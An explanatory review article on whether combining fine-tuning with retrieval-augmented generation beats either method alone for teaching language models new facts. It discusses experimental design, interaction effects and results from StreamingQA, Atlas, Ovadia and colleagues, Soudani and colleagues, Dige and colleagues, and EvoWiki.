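# Combining fine-tuning with retrieval: does it beat either alone?

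## Two ways to give a model new facts, and how to test whether they add up

A large language model is a program that continues text using its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on a very large collection of writing. Any fact it produces unaided comes from those weights, so it lacks facts from after the collection's end date. Developers can supply newer facts by training the model further, which changes the weights (fine-tuning), or by putting text that contains the facts in the model's prompt, usually text that a search system has found (retrieval). They can also do both. Several research groups have tested whether the combination works better than one method alone. Their results conflict, partly because they trained their models on different things and partly because they defined "better" differently.

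### Where a model's knowledge ends

During training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Once the developers stop training, later conversations don't change the weights. A model's *cutoff date* is the date its training data ends.

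Developers seldom move this date between releases. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *LLMLagBench*: further training of a large model can be impractical, and it can damage what the model learned before. Even new models therefore lag behind events. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model's release date as 1 September 2026 and its cutoff as June 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff for its successor, Fable 5.2.

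A single cutoff date only approximates where a model's knowledge ends. Anthropic defines the date it publishes as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, which is the date a model's knowledge of a particular source actually reaches. It attributes the gap partly to web crawls that contain text older than the crawl. To test a model on new facts, an experimenter has to choose events well after the reported date, or some questions will test what the model already knew.

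Suppose the Harbour Museum appointed Ana Lindqvist director two months after a model's training cutoff. A user asks who runs the museum and puts nothing else in the prompt. This is a *closed-book* question, and the model will probably name the previous director, guess, or decline to answer. *Knowledge in the weights* means the facts a model can produce when asked this way. *In-context knowledge* means the facts it reads in its prompt, whether they came from a search or a person.

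### Changing the weights

*Continued pretraining* resumes the original training on new documents. The developer loads a saved copy of the model, feeds it the museum's press releases, and minimises the same quantity as before, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right token. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval*, call this method unsupervised fine-tuning. They note that it usually needs a much lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment) than the original training, or the model forgets. They also point out that a model can memorise a sentence without knowing what it contains. For example, a model can learn to complete "The museum has appointed Ana" and still fail on "Who runs the Harbour Museum?", because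 the fact never appears in that form in the press release.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on questions paired with their answers. The developer, or another language model working from the new documents, writes pairs such as "Who directs the Harbour Museum?" and "Ana Lindqvist", and the loss typically counts only the answer's tokens. This training can put the fact in the weights, and it also teaches the model the length, format and amount of explanation an answer should have. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* that these two effects are hard to separate afterwards, and much of the design described below is meant to separate them.

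Either kind of training can change all the weights or only a small set of added ones. The usual small set is a *LoRA adapter* (short for low-rank adaptation). Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Where the original model multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the adapted model multiplies by

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

and training changes only $B$ and $A$, while $W$ stays fixed. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. $B$ has 4,096 rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has the reverse shape, so with $r = 16$ they hold about 131,000 numbers between them, under one percent of the total. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the addition counts. Yang and colleagues use $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. While it is attached, though, it affects every input, including questions about old facts, so fixing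 $W$ limits the damage that training can do without ruling it out.

### Putting the facts in the prompt

*Retrieval*, short for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches a document collection for text relevant to a question and puts that text in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

Before any question arrives, a program splits the documents into chunks, because whole documents would fill the prompt with irrelevant text. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a test set that sorts facts into stable, evolved and uncharted (entirely new) ones, uses chunks of 256 tokens. Yang and colleagues use chunks of 1,000 tokens and overlap neighbouring chunks by 300, so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one chunk.

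The search then scores every chunk against the question. The older method counts shared words, usually with a formula called BM25, which gives a rare word such as "Lindqvist" far more weight than a common one. If the question asks who "runs" the museum, a chunk that calls her its "director" gets no credit for that word. The alternative is to compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system ranks the chunks by the dot product or the angle between each chunk's embedding and the question's. This catches paraphrases, but it may rank a chunk about another museum's director nearly as high.

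Finally, the system takes the *top k* chunks, the k with the best scores, and pastes them in front of the question. Ovadia and colleagues try values of k up to 5, and Tang and colleagues use 15. Yang and colleagues fetch 20 chunks, then keep the best 4 using a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each chunk together.

Each of these steps can lose the answer. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists three ways this happens: chunking scatters the evidence, the top k passages may not contain all of it, and the prompt has limited room for them. *Multi-hop questions*, whose answers require joining two or more facts, are especially vulnerable. Answering "Where did the director of the Harbour Museum go to school?" requires both the appointment notice and a biography of Lindqvist. The question doesn't name Lindqvist and the biography may never mention the museum, so neither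 kind of search has much to connect them.

### Four cells and two meanings of "synergy"

The basic experiment has four conditions: the original model and the trained model, each tested with and without retrieved documents. The *combined arm* is the condition in which the model has trained on the new material and also gets documents in its prompt. Here are invented scores, in percent of questions correct:

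| | No documents in the prompt | Retrieved documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 60 |
| Trained model | 30 | 65 |

Testing whether the benefits of fine-tuning and retrieval add up requires four conditions: neither method, fine-tuning alone, retrieval alone, and both together. Ovadia and colleagues test all four. Yang and colleagues test an untreated model, retrieval, and two kinds of training, but not retrieval and training together, so their design can rank the methods but can't show whether the benefits add up.

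When authors write that training and retrieval show "synergy", they may mean that the combined score exceeds the better of the two single-method scores. In the table it does, 65 against 60. Or they may mean that the methods give more together than the sum of their separate gains. The test for that is the *interaction*, the combined score minus the two single-method scores plus the untreated score:

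$$65 - 30 - 60 + 20 = -5$$

Training alone gains 10 points and retrieval alone gains 40, so if the gains added up, the combined arm would score 70. It falls 5 short, because training adds only 5 points when the model also has documents. On these numbers, the combination beats either method alone, but the two methods don't reinforce each other. Tang and colleagues describe a synergistic effect, but they are comparing the combination with retrieval on an untuned model, which doesn't show whether the interaction is positive or negative.

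A positive interaction doesn't guarantee a useful combination either. Suppose a model scores 40 untreated, 20 with training alone, 60 with retrieval alone and 50 with both. Adding training to retrieval lowers the score by 10 points, but the interaction is +10 because training lowers the score by 20 points without documents. For a developer deciding whether to pay for training on top of retrieval, comparing the combination with the better single method is more useful. The interaction helps more with explaining how the methods work.

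The interaction also needs careful interpretation because a question can go from wrong to right only once. In the first example, the original model gets 80 out of 100 questions wrong. Retrieval corrects 40 of these, and training corrects 10. Suppose that neither method makes a right answer wrong, and that training's 10 are split evenly between questions that retrieval corrects and questions that it doesn't. Then 5 of the 10 overlap with retrieval's 40, so the two methods together correct 45 and the score is 65. An interaction of −5 is therefore what two methods would produce if they worked independently and didn't interfere with each other.

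With stronger methods, the effect becomes unavoidable. If training alone scored 60 and retrieval alone 90, from the same start of 20, a perfect combined score of 100 would still give an interaction of −30. The interaction is also noisy because it combines the errors of four measurements. On a test of 400 questions, the scores in the table would give it a standard error of about 4.6 points if each cell used a separate sample. Using the same questions in every cell usually reduces that error, but a value of −5 from one small test is still weak evidence.

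### Why both might help, or hurt

The simplest reason to expect a gain from combining the methods is that a trained model may still have the answer in its weights when search returns nothing useful. Tang and colleagues give this explanation for the benefit they see. In the museum example, search easily finds the appointment notice but misses the biography, which the weights could supply.

Training may also improve the way a model uses passages, depending on whether the training examples included them. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, report that models trained with documents in the prompt attend to them more strongly and depend less on their weights. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, argue that when the prompt already contains the relevant information during training, a model can lower its loss by using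 it directly and has less need to store it. They prove a more limited result, that the minimum amount of information the weights must hold to reach a given error rate never rises as the prompt gets longer, because a model can always ignore the extra text. Real training may not reach that minimum, but the result gives a reason to think that the two sources of gain may conflict, because training a model to read better may leave fewer facts in its weights to cover for a failed search.

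The main reason to expect a loss is forgetting. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes how updates that fit the new data also shift the model's internal representations in directions that overwrite earlier knowledge. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) treats this as the chief risk of continued pretraining and describes a common remedy, mixing old training data in with the new. A model can lose skills as well as facts. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) concerns the ability to extract and understand information from the prompt. A model that loses some of that ability gets less out of every retrieved passage.

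A trained model may also ignore a prompt it is able to use. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers includes no passages, and *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* notes that this encourages reliance on the weights. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) describe how reliance on the prompt first grows and then declines during instruction fine-tuning. Ignoring the prompt does most harm in a *knowledge conflict*, where what the model learned in training disagrees with what its prompt says. If Lindqvist resigns after the model has trained on her appointment, the newest retrieved article is right and the weights are wrong. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) distinguishes this from contradictions among the retrieved passages and contradictions within the weights. Training can create contradictions within the weights by teaching the new director's name without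 erasing the old one.

### Two controls

The four scores show how large a gain is, but not what caused it. In the invented example, the 5 points that training adds to retrieval could come from new facts in the weights, better reading of the retrieved text, or merely answers in a format that the scoring rule accepts.

One control is *gold context*, in which the experimenter skips the search and gives the model the passage that contains the answer. Tang and colleagues use a single sentence from Wikipedia and treat the resulting score as an upper bound. If the original and the trained model both score 85 this way, training adds nothing when the model has the right passage, and the 5 points it added with ordinary retrieval probably came from questions on which the search had failed. If the trained model scores 90 and the original 85, training has made it better at reading or at phrasing its answers.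 But a single correct sentence is much easier to use than fifteen chunks of mixed quality, so a model that had learned to pick out the good chunk might show no advantage here.

The other control trains a second copy of the model on questions about unrelated documents, with the same number of examples in the same format. This copy learns how to answer but none of the relevant facts. If, with retrieval, the original model scores 60, this copy scores 64, and the model trained on the new material scores 65, then about 4 of the 5 points gained have nothing to do with the new facts. If the copy instead drops to 55, the training procedure itself did harm, either by making the model forget or by teaching it to ignore the prompt, and a conflict over the new facts cannot be the cause.

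The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two training sets match, including in any passages in the training prompts, whether those passages contain the answer or are distractors. Uzunoglu and colleagues, for example, put eight documents in every fine-tuning prompt and vary only whether none, four or all eight come from the question's subject.

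## The first tests, 2022 to 2024, and why they disagreed

### Fresh articles, old weights

*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an organisation that adds new articles to its document collection every day must also keep retraining its model. It used about 11 million English news articles published between 2007 and 2020. Each test question has a date in 2020. For example, one dated 30 May asks what Donald Trump calls the plan to speed up a COVID-19 vaccine (Operation Warp Speed). A language model wrote about 28,000 of the questions and people wrote 8,800. Roughly half are *recent* questions, about articles from the month before the question's date. The rest are about articles from as far back as 2007.

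The researchers compared three versions of each model. The stale version was trained on news up to the end of 2019. The fine-tuned version was the stale one after continued pretraining on the 2020 articles, a month at a time. The retrained version was trained from scratch on the whole collection, including 2020. All three were then trained to answer questions from 2019 or earlier, with retrieved passages in the prompt for the versions meant for retrieval. This last stage couldn't teach any facts from 2020, but it gave the retrieval versions practice at reading passages just before the test.

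There were two retrieval systems. The simpler one fetches 20 passages, processes each separately, and uses the same 448-million-parameter model as the closed-book test. The other, called Fusion-in-Decoder, uses a different model (T5) and processes 64 passages together. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. They cover the recent questions that people wrote, with both systems able to search the 2020 articles.

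| | Stale weights | Fine-tuned monthly | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 15.3 | 19.4 | 19.9 |
| Retrieval, 20 passages separately | 26.9 | 26.8 | 28.9 |
| Retrieval, 64 passages together | 38.0 | 41.4 | 39.7 |
| Gold context (T5) | 56.8 | 57.2 | 57.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the fresh articles. With stale weights, the T5 system scored 18.4 when its collection ended three quarters before the question, and 38.2 when the collection covered the question's own quarter. No update to the weights helped nearly as much, but updating them still added up to 3.3 points on top of the gain from fresh articles. Retraining was therefore much less important with fresh articles, but still useful. One month of fine-tuning also took 95 percent fewer steps than full retraining.

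The first two rows use the same underlying weights, so their four scores are enough to calculate the interaction between retraining and retrieval. Retraining raised the score by 4.6 points closed-book and by 2.0 points with retrieved passages, so the interaction was −2.6 points. Combining the two methods beat either alone, though their gains partly overlapped.

The gold-context row suggests that fine-tuning helped mostly by making up for failed searches. Monthly fine-tuning added 3.3 points to the T5 system with ordinary search, but only 0.4 when the experimenters supplied the right article. Searches failed often. On recent machine-written questions, the top 20 results included the right passage only 57 percent of the time. Liška and colleagues also found that search did worse on questions about frequently mentioned people and organisations, because so many articles mention them. A model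 learns those names best from training, so the two methods tended to fail on different questions.

On the older machine-written questions, monthly fine-tuning lowered the simpler system's score from 30.2 to 28.8, an early hint of the trouble that later studies would report. The T5 system gained about a point on the same questions.

A few months later, *Atlas* (2022) tested swapping the whole collection for one from another year. Atlas is an 11-billion-parameter language model trained together with its own search system. The test used questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott plays for (Arsenal, then Everton). After tuning on 248 of these with the 2017 answers and a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, the model gave the correct 2017 answer to 57.7 percent of 806 other questions. With a 2020 copy of Wikipedia and no other change, it gave the correct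 2020 answer to 53.1 percent. A closed-book T5 model, which has no collection to swap, scored 12.1 percent for 2017 and, even after tuning on 2020 answers, 3.6 percent for 2020.

Tuning Atlas on 2020 answers, with the 2020 Wikipedia, raised its 2020 score from 53.1 to 60.5. The gain probably didn't come from new knowledge in the weights, because the 248 tuning questions were separate from the test questions and the same tuning barely changed T5's score. With the 2020 Wikipedia, Atlas gave the outdated answer 10.2 percent of the time after tuning on 2017 answers, but 3.5 percent after tuning on 2020 answers, a drop nearly as large as the gain in score. Perhaps the 2017 answers matched information already in the weights, and tuning on them encouraged the model to rely on its memory. The experiment tested only a small amount of question-and-answer training, so it can't show what continued pretraining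 on the 2020 articles would have added.

The newest collection isn't always the best, either. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries gathered over a short period, Atlas scored 64.0 with Wikipedia as of December 2018, close to when people typed the queries. It scored 59.6 with Wikipedia as of December 2021, by which time some of the reference answers were out of date.

### Training that made retrieval worse

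By 2023, developers could download a capable general-purpose model, and many wanted to add their own documents to it without building a special reading system. Ovadia and colleagues tested the downloadable models Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2, each with about 7 billion parameters. To test new facts, they used Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-option multiple-choice questions from these articles.

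One version of each model had continued pretraining on the original article text alone. Another was also trained on ten paraphrases of every chunk, again written by GPT-4, to present each fact in many wordings. These two versions and the untuned model were each tested with and without retrieval, making six conditions per model. Scores are percentages of questions correct, and guessing would give 25.

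| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Trained on original text | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Trained with paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Retrieval alone | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Original text, plus retrieval | 81.0 | 32.6 | 82.0 |
| Paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Retrieval alone has the highest score in every column. Adding the better kind of training to it lowered the score by 4.5 points for Mistral, 5.0 for Orca 2 and 6.5 for Llama 2. With 910 questions, and treating the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of Mistral's drop is about 1.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

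Training with paraphrases gave Mistral 10.7 points closed-book, and retrieval gave it 39.4. If the two had worked independently, in the sense of the earlier worked example, the combination would have scored about 90. It scored 83, which is lower than retrieval alone. Overlap in the questions the two methods correct can't fully explain that drop, so the training must have made some questions harder to answer with documents.

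A knowledge conflict is a poor explanation for that, because the training text and the retrieved text came from the same articles and should agree. Damage to the model's general ability to use a prompt fits better, and Llama 2 looks like an extreme case. After training on the original text, it did worse than guessing, and it scored lower with retrieved passages than the base model did without them. But Ovadia and colleagues didn't test the trained models with gold context or train a copy on unrelated text, so their experiment can't separate forgetting from a learned tendency to ignore the prompt.

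Two features of the test favoured retrieval. Each question had its own chunk of the collection that contained the answer, and that chunk was usually easy to find. Continued pretraining also teaches facts poorly when the model sees each one only a few times. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases, so Ovadia and colleagues suggested that models need many variations of a fact to learn it (later work, described under EntiGraph, took this much further). They also tested older knowledge with subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Those questions did not come from the documents, and combining fine-tuning with retrieval sometimes did better than retrieval alone and sometimes did worse.

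### Two smaller tests

*Investigating the performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and fine-tuning* (Lakatos, Pollner and colleagues, March 2024) reported a more drastic failure. The researchers used a model to write up to five questions for each paragraph of scientific papers on corn cultivation, urban monitoring and COVID-19, then fine-tuned several models of 6 to 7 billion parameters on the results. For retrieval they used Llama 2 7B, with and without fine-tuning. They also varied the search threshold. At 0 the system accepts every passage, and at 1.0 it accepts only a perfect match, which in practice means none.

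The untreated model did best at a threshold of 0.5, while the fine-tuned model did best at 1.0, where it received no context. Average scores on ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the answer, showed the same pattern. Adding retrieval raised the untreated model's score from 0.14 to 0.29 but lowered the fine-tuned model's from 0.25 to 0.23.

Two problems weaken this evidence. The fine-tuning average covers several models while the retrieval averages cover only Llama 2, so the four numbers aren't directly comparable. The measures also score how closely an answer matches a reference passage in wording or general meaning, not whether it is correct, so a model trained to write in the style of these papers can score well on wording while getting the facts wrong. On the measure closest to meaning, the similarity of sentence embeddings, fine-tuning hardly improved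 on the untreated model (0.36 against 0.34), while retrieval reached 0.54. Still, the threshold result compares Llama 2 only with itself, and it suggests that training on questions without passages left the model unable to benefit from passages later.

*Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2024) reports a much larger comparison, with all four conditions for twelve models on three sets of questions. The questions cover obscure facts rather than new ones, and a typical one asks for the birthplace of a little-known person. The researchers had a language model write question-and-answer pairs from the opening section of each relevant Wikipedia page, then trained LoRA adapters on them. In the main comparison, they supplied that opening section directly instead of searching for it, which makes it close to a gold-context test.

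These are the results for five of the models on PopQA, one of the three question sets, in percent correct:

| | Untreated | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 small (80 million parameters) | 2.7 | 7.3 | 47.5 | 61.4 |
| StableLM 2 (1.6 billion) | 17.0 | 21.8 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 21.5 | 30.7 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 2 chat (7 billion) | 26.1 | 27.7 | 81.2 | 80.2 |
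| Llama 3 chat (8 billion) | 32.5 | 32.8 | 81.3 | 81.5 |

The split by size holds across the three question sets. The combination beat retrieval alone in 20 of 21 comparisons for models of up to 3 billion parameters, but in only 5 of 15 for models of 7 billion and above. Soudani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens the larger models' ability to reason over the prompt, but the losses are mostly small, and one 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, gained 3 to 5 points on two of the sets.

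The smallest model's interaction is positive: 61.4 − 7.3 − 47.5 + 2.7 = +9.3. But its closed-book score after training was only 7.3, so its weights held very little knowledge to combine with the retrieved text. Before training, it failed on more than half the questions even with the right paragraph in its prompt. Training on short factual questions most likely taught it to extract short factual answers, which the larger models could already do.

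If that's what the training supplies, a better prompt might supply it without any training. The researchers tried picking out the most relevant sentence in three retrieved documents and repeating either that sentence or the document containing it at the top of the prompt. The better of these two variants, with an untrained model, beat fine-tuning combined with retrieval in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by less than a point.

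### The reply to Ovadia and colleagues

At the end of 2024, Dige, Willes and Emerson, in *Evaluating RAG System Performance*, objected that Ovadia and colleagues' result rested on small open models and that a basic form of continued pretraining "may be limiting". They ran one experiment to address each objection.

The first used two versions of GPT-4, a far larger model, with training cutoffs in April and December 2023. The questions came from 609 news articles published between September and December 2023, so only the newer version could have seen them in training. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Without retrieval, the older version scored 0.292 and the newer one 0.377. With retrieval, they scored 0.500 and 0.514.

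So knowledge in the weights added 0.085 closed-book and 0.014 with documents. The interaction was −0.071, but results with retrieval did not get worse. This isn't strong evidence for combining the methods, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, and Dige and colleagues could only assume that the newer one had trained on the articles. A full pretraining update by the developer also differs from adding a few documents to a finished model, because it mixes the new text with an enormous amount of other material.

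The second experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with an adapter on 500 decisions of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice from April to August 2024. Instead of plain text, the training data was a mixture of tasks made from the decisions, including reading comprehension and summaries. The model then answered questions about those 500 cases and about 100 later cases that were not in the training data. In both tests, retrieval could search the relevant decisions.

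| | Cases in the training data | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.284 | 0.291 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.336 | 0.356 |
| Retrieval | 0.562 | 0.524 |
| Both | 0.582 | 0.580 |

The combined arm scores highest in both columns, the opposite of what Ovadia and colleagues found. But its lead over retrieval on the training cases is 0.020, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the difference could easily be noise. The larger gain, 0.056, is on cases the model had never trained on, but this is also uncertain, with only 86 questions.

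In the second column of Dige and colleagues' results, fine-tuning helped at least as much on the later cases, where it could not have taught the model the relevant facts. This casts doubt on their view that the closed-book improvement is a sign of updated knowledge. The later cases work much like the unrelated-documents control described earlier, and here that control accounts for the entire closed-book gain. The model probably became better at legal language, or at writing the kind of answer the grader preferred. Answer style clearly affected the scores. With retrieval, the untuned Llama 3 8B outscored GPT-4, whose answers were over 50 percent longer and, in a small sample the researchers inspected, matched the targets less closely.

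The experiment supports the original objection about the style of training better than the one about model size. An 8-billion-parameter model is about as small as the ones Ovadia and colleagues used, but with a different kind of training, combining fine-tuning with retrieval no longer reduced its accuracy.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ most in the last stage of training before the test. In *StreamingQA*, the retrieval models finished by training on questions with passages in the prompt, and the updated versions did this after training on the new articles. This last stage could have repaired any damage that training on the articles did to their reading. Ovadia and colleagues tested their models straight after training on plain text. Lakatos and colleagues finished by training on questions without passages, which is most likely to encourage answering from memory. Dige and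 colleagues included reading comprehension and got a small gain. The order of training fits the results well, although no early study varied it while holding everything else fixed. Training a model specifically to read retrieved passages later became a method called RAFT.

How much a model learns also depends on the form of its training text. Yang and colleagues revisited this in 2026 using events from 2024. Mistral 7B scored 27.6 percent correct with neither fine-tuning nor retrieval, 32.0 percent after training on plain text, 65.4 percent with retrieval, and 81.3 percent after training on questions and answers (supervised fine-tuning). Taken at face value, supervised fine-tuning beats retrieval by 16 points, the reverse of what the earlier studies found.

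Some of that lead probably comes from the study's design. One AI model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same 200-token passages, so many of the test questions must cover facts that the training questions already covered. The fine-tuned model also had thousands of examples of the test's multiple-choice format, while the retrieval prompt had three. The plain-text result, however, may be too low. Yang and colleagues describe cutting training sequences to 300 tokens, and if they did this to the 1,000-token chunks used for continued pretraining, the model was not trained on most of the text. The study did not test fine-tuning and retrieval together, so it doesn't show how the question-and-answer training would have affected retrieval.

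How much fine-tuning changes the weights matters separately from the content it teaches. Soudani and colleagues trained StableLM 2 on the same questions in two ways, once with an adapter and once by changing all the weights. Full fine-tuning stored more facts, with a closed-book score (without retrieval) on PopQA of 25.7, against 21.8 for the adapter. But with the right paragraph in the prompt, the fully tuned model scored 32.5, compared with 82.1 for the adapter model and 76.1 for the model without fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning therefore raised the closed-book score by about 9 points but lowered the score with the paragraph by more than 40. When the training set was larger but its questions were of lower quality, the fully tuned model scored only 5.9 with the paragraph. This is the clearest evidence from the period that training on the same facts can help or ruin a combination with retrieval,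 depending on the training method. It also makes the failure in Lakatos and colleagues less surprising, since they used a learning rate ten times that of Dige and colleagues and mention no adapter.

Search quality may also affect the result. If knowledge in the weights helps mainly when retrieval fails, fine-tuning should add more to a bad search than to a good one. Soudani and colleagues tested several search methods, passing only the top document to the model, and the table shows how many points fine-tuning added with each. DPR, which compares embeddings, ranked the right document first more often than BM25, which matches words, on all three question sets.

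| | PopQA | WitQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BM25 | +2.3 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPR | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, right paragraph supplied | +0.3 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| StableLM 2, BM25 | +3.9 | +5.2 | +8.3 |
| StableLM 2, DPR | +5.7 | +6.0 | +7.4 |
| StableLM 2, right paragraph supplied | +6.0 | +5.1 | +8.1 |

For Llama 3, the gain shrinks as the search improves, as predicted, and is gone or slightly negative when the model has the right paragraph. That agrees with the gold-context result in *StreamingQA*. It also helps explain the losses in Ovadia and colleagues, where the search was so good that it left few failures for stored facts to make up for, while any harm from training still had its full effect. StableLM 2's gain, by contrast, is about the same whatever the search finds, as one would expect if training mostly improved its reading or the form of its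 answers.

Even StableLM 2 gained much less from fine-tuning when the prompt included three DPR documents instead of one. Its gain fell from 5.7 points to 1.4 on PopQA and from 7.4 to 1.2 on EntityQuestions. Llama 3 gained 0.7 points on EntityQuestions with one document but lost 2.2 with three. Most working systems retrieve several documents, so comparisons that allow only one probably make fine-tuning look more useful than it would be in practice.

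Differences in scoring explain some of the remaining disagreement. Ovadia and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where a model gets little credit for learning to phrase an answer well. The studies that found gains mostly had models write their own answers and compared those with a reference answer, so a model that learned to answer briefly and in the expected form could score higher without knowing or understanding more.

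## EvoWiki: a reported synergy on changed and new facts

A model that learned an older version of a fact has to stop giving the old answer as well as learn the new one, while a model with no information about the fact only has to learn it. EvoWiki separates these two cases, which the early studies mostly lumped together. Tang and colleagues released it in 2024 and published it at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2025. The published version keeps the original scores and adds sample answers and tests of two much larger models.

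### Sorting facts by date

EvoWiki's facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Ashley Neal, occupation, driving instructor". Tang and colleagues compared copies of the database from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. The January date approximates the models' training cutoff. A fact that is the same in all three copies is *stable*. A fact that existed in September 2021 and later changed is *evolved*. A fact that appeared only after January 2024 is *uncharted*.

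Wikidata can change when nothing in the world has, for example when an editor fills in the birthplace of someone born in 1950. To filter out some of these edits, EvoWiki also compared Wikipedia pages from the same three dates, using only facts about people. For a stable fact, all three versions of the page had to mention the value. For an evolved or uncharted fact, the May 2024 version had to mention it and the earlier version could not. The sentence that mentions the value also serves as the gold context.

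These labels are only approximate. An evolved fact may have changed as early as 2022, so the new version could already be in a model's training data. An uncharted fact may be an old one that reached Wikipedia late, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. An "outdated" answer can also be correct. For example, one question asks which record labels are associated with the pianist Yundi, without limiting it to current labels, but the reference answers are EMI Classics and Warner Classics. Four researchers rated a sample of 180 questions, and the reference answers earned between 91 and 95 percent of the maximum score for accuracy, depending on the kind of fact.

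EvoWiki's multi-hop questions have two or three steps. One example is which entity the sprinter Ksenija Zadorina's country of citizenship follows. She is a citizen of Russia, and Russia followed the Soviet Union. A program assembled these questions from templates, and GPT-4o-mini reworded them to sound more natural.

In total there are 3,819 questions about stable facts, 3,491 about evolved ones and 2,954 about uncharted ones. Tang and colleagues don't say how many of these are single-hop, but the counts can be inferred from the percentages they report. All the single-hop scores for evolved facts fit a set of 1,337 questions (6.96 percent, for instance, is 93 of them). The same method gives 1,493 for stable facts and 1,135 for uncharted ones. These counts can be used to estimate how much of a difference in scores could be chance.

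### The training and the search

The two models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Tang and colleagues searched the roughly 15,000 Wikipedia pages that contain the answers with BM25 and with Contriever, which compares embeddings. Contriever did much better. On stable single-hop questions, for example, Llama without further fine-tuning scored 77.90 with Contriever and 59.41 with BM25. The researchers combined training only with Contriever, so "retrieval" below means Contriever.

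For continued pretraining, they trained three times on the plain text of the same 15,000 pages. For supervised fine-tuning, they had Llama write six questions with answers for each chunk of up to 512 tokens. This produced 552,000 pairs, or about 37 per page, and they trained on these three times as well. Each training example was limited to 256 tokens, which left no room for its source chunk, so the models practised answering without passages. Both kinds of training used LoRA adapters.

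The training questions overlap heavily with the test in their facts but less in their wording. Every tested fact appears on a page that was also used to write training questions, and with 37 questions per page, many of them probably ask about that fact. But Llama's instructions were to write "really complex and difficult" questions with plenty of background, while a typical test question is "What is the occupation of Ashley Neal?" Tang and colleagues don't report the size of the overlap. This setup reasonably imitates an organisation training a model on its own documents, though it gives fine-tuning a better chance than training questions about randomly selected facts would.

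The collection similarly favours retrieval because it contains no pages unrelated to the test. When the researchers added 370,000 random Wikipedia articles, untuned Llama's single-hop score fell from 77.90 to 68.92 on stable facts, from 48.99 to 44.28 on evolved facts and from 72.69 to 64.85 on uncharted facts. They tested the trained models only with the small collection, so EvoWiki's results for combining fine-tuning with retrieval can't show whether knowledge in the weights helps more when search is worse, as the early studies suggested.

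### Single-hop questions: a gain that depends on the training

Here are the single-hop results with supervised fine-tuning, in percent correct. Tang and colleagues report only the scores, not the interactions or the differences and standard errors derived from them below.

| | Neither | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stable | 31.61 | 36.97 | 77.90 | 82.85 | −0.41 |
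| Llama, evolved | 6.96 | 8.53 | 48.99 | 57.22 | +6.66 |
| Llama, uncharted | 10.84 | 15.15 | 72.69 | 78.85 | +1.85 |
| Mistral, stable | 29.81 | 38.31 | 73.14 | 80.44 | −1.20 |
| Mistral, evolved | 5.83 | 10.77 | 52.43 | 61.78 | +4.41 |
| Mistral, uncharted | 10.04 | 16.30 | 71.89 | 76.04 | −2.11 |

Combining fine-tuning with retrieval beats either method alone in every row. Most of the gain comes from retrieval, and fine-tuning adds another 4 to 9 points. That addition is useful to a developer who already has a search system, and it contradicts the losses that Ovadia and colleagues found.

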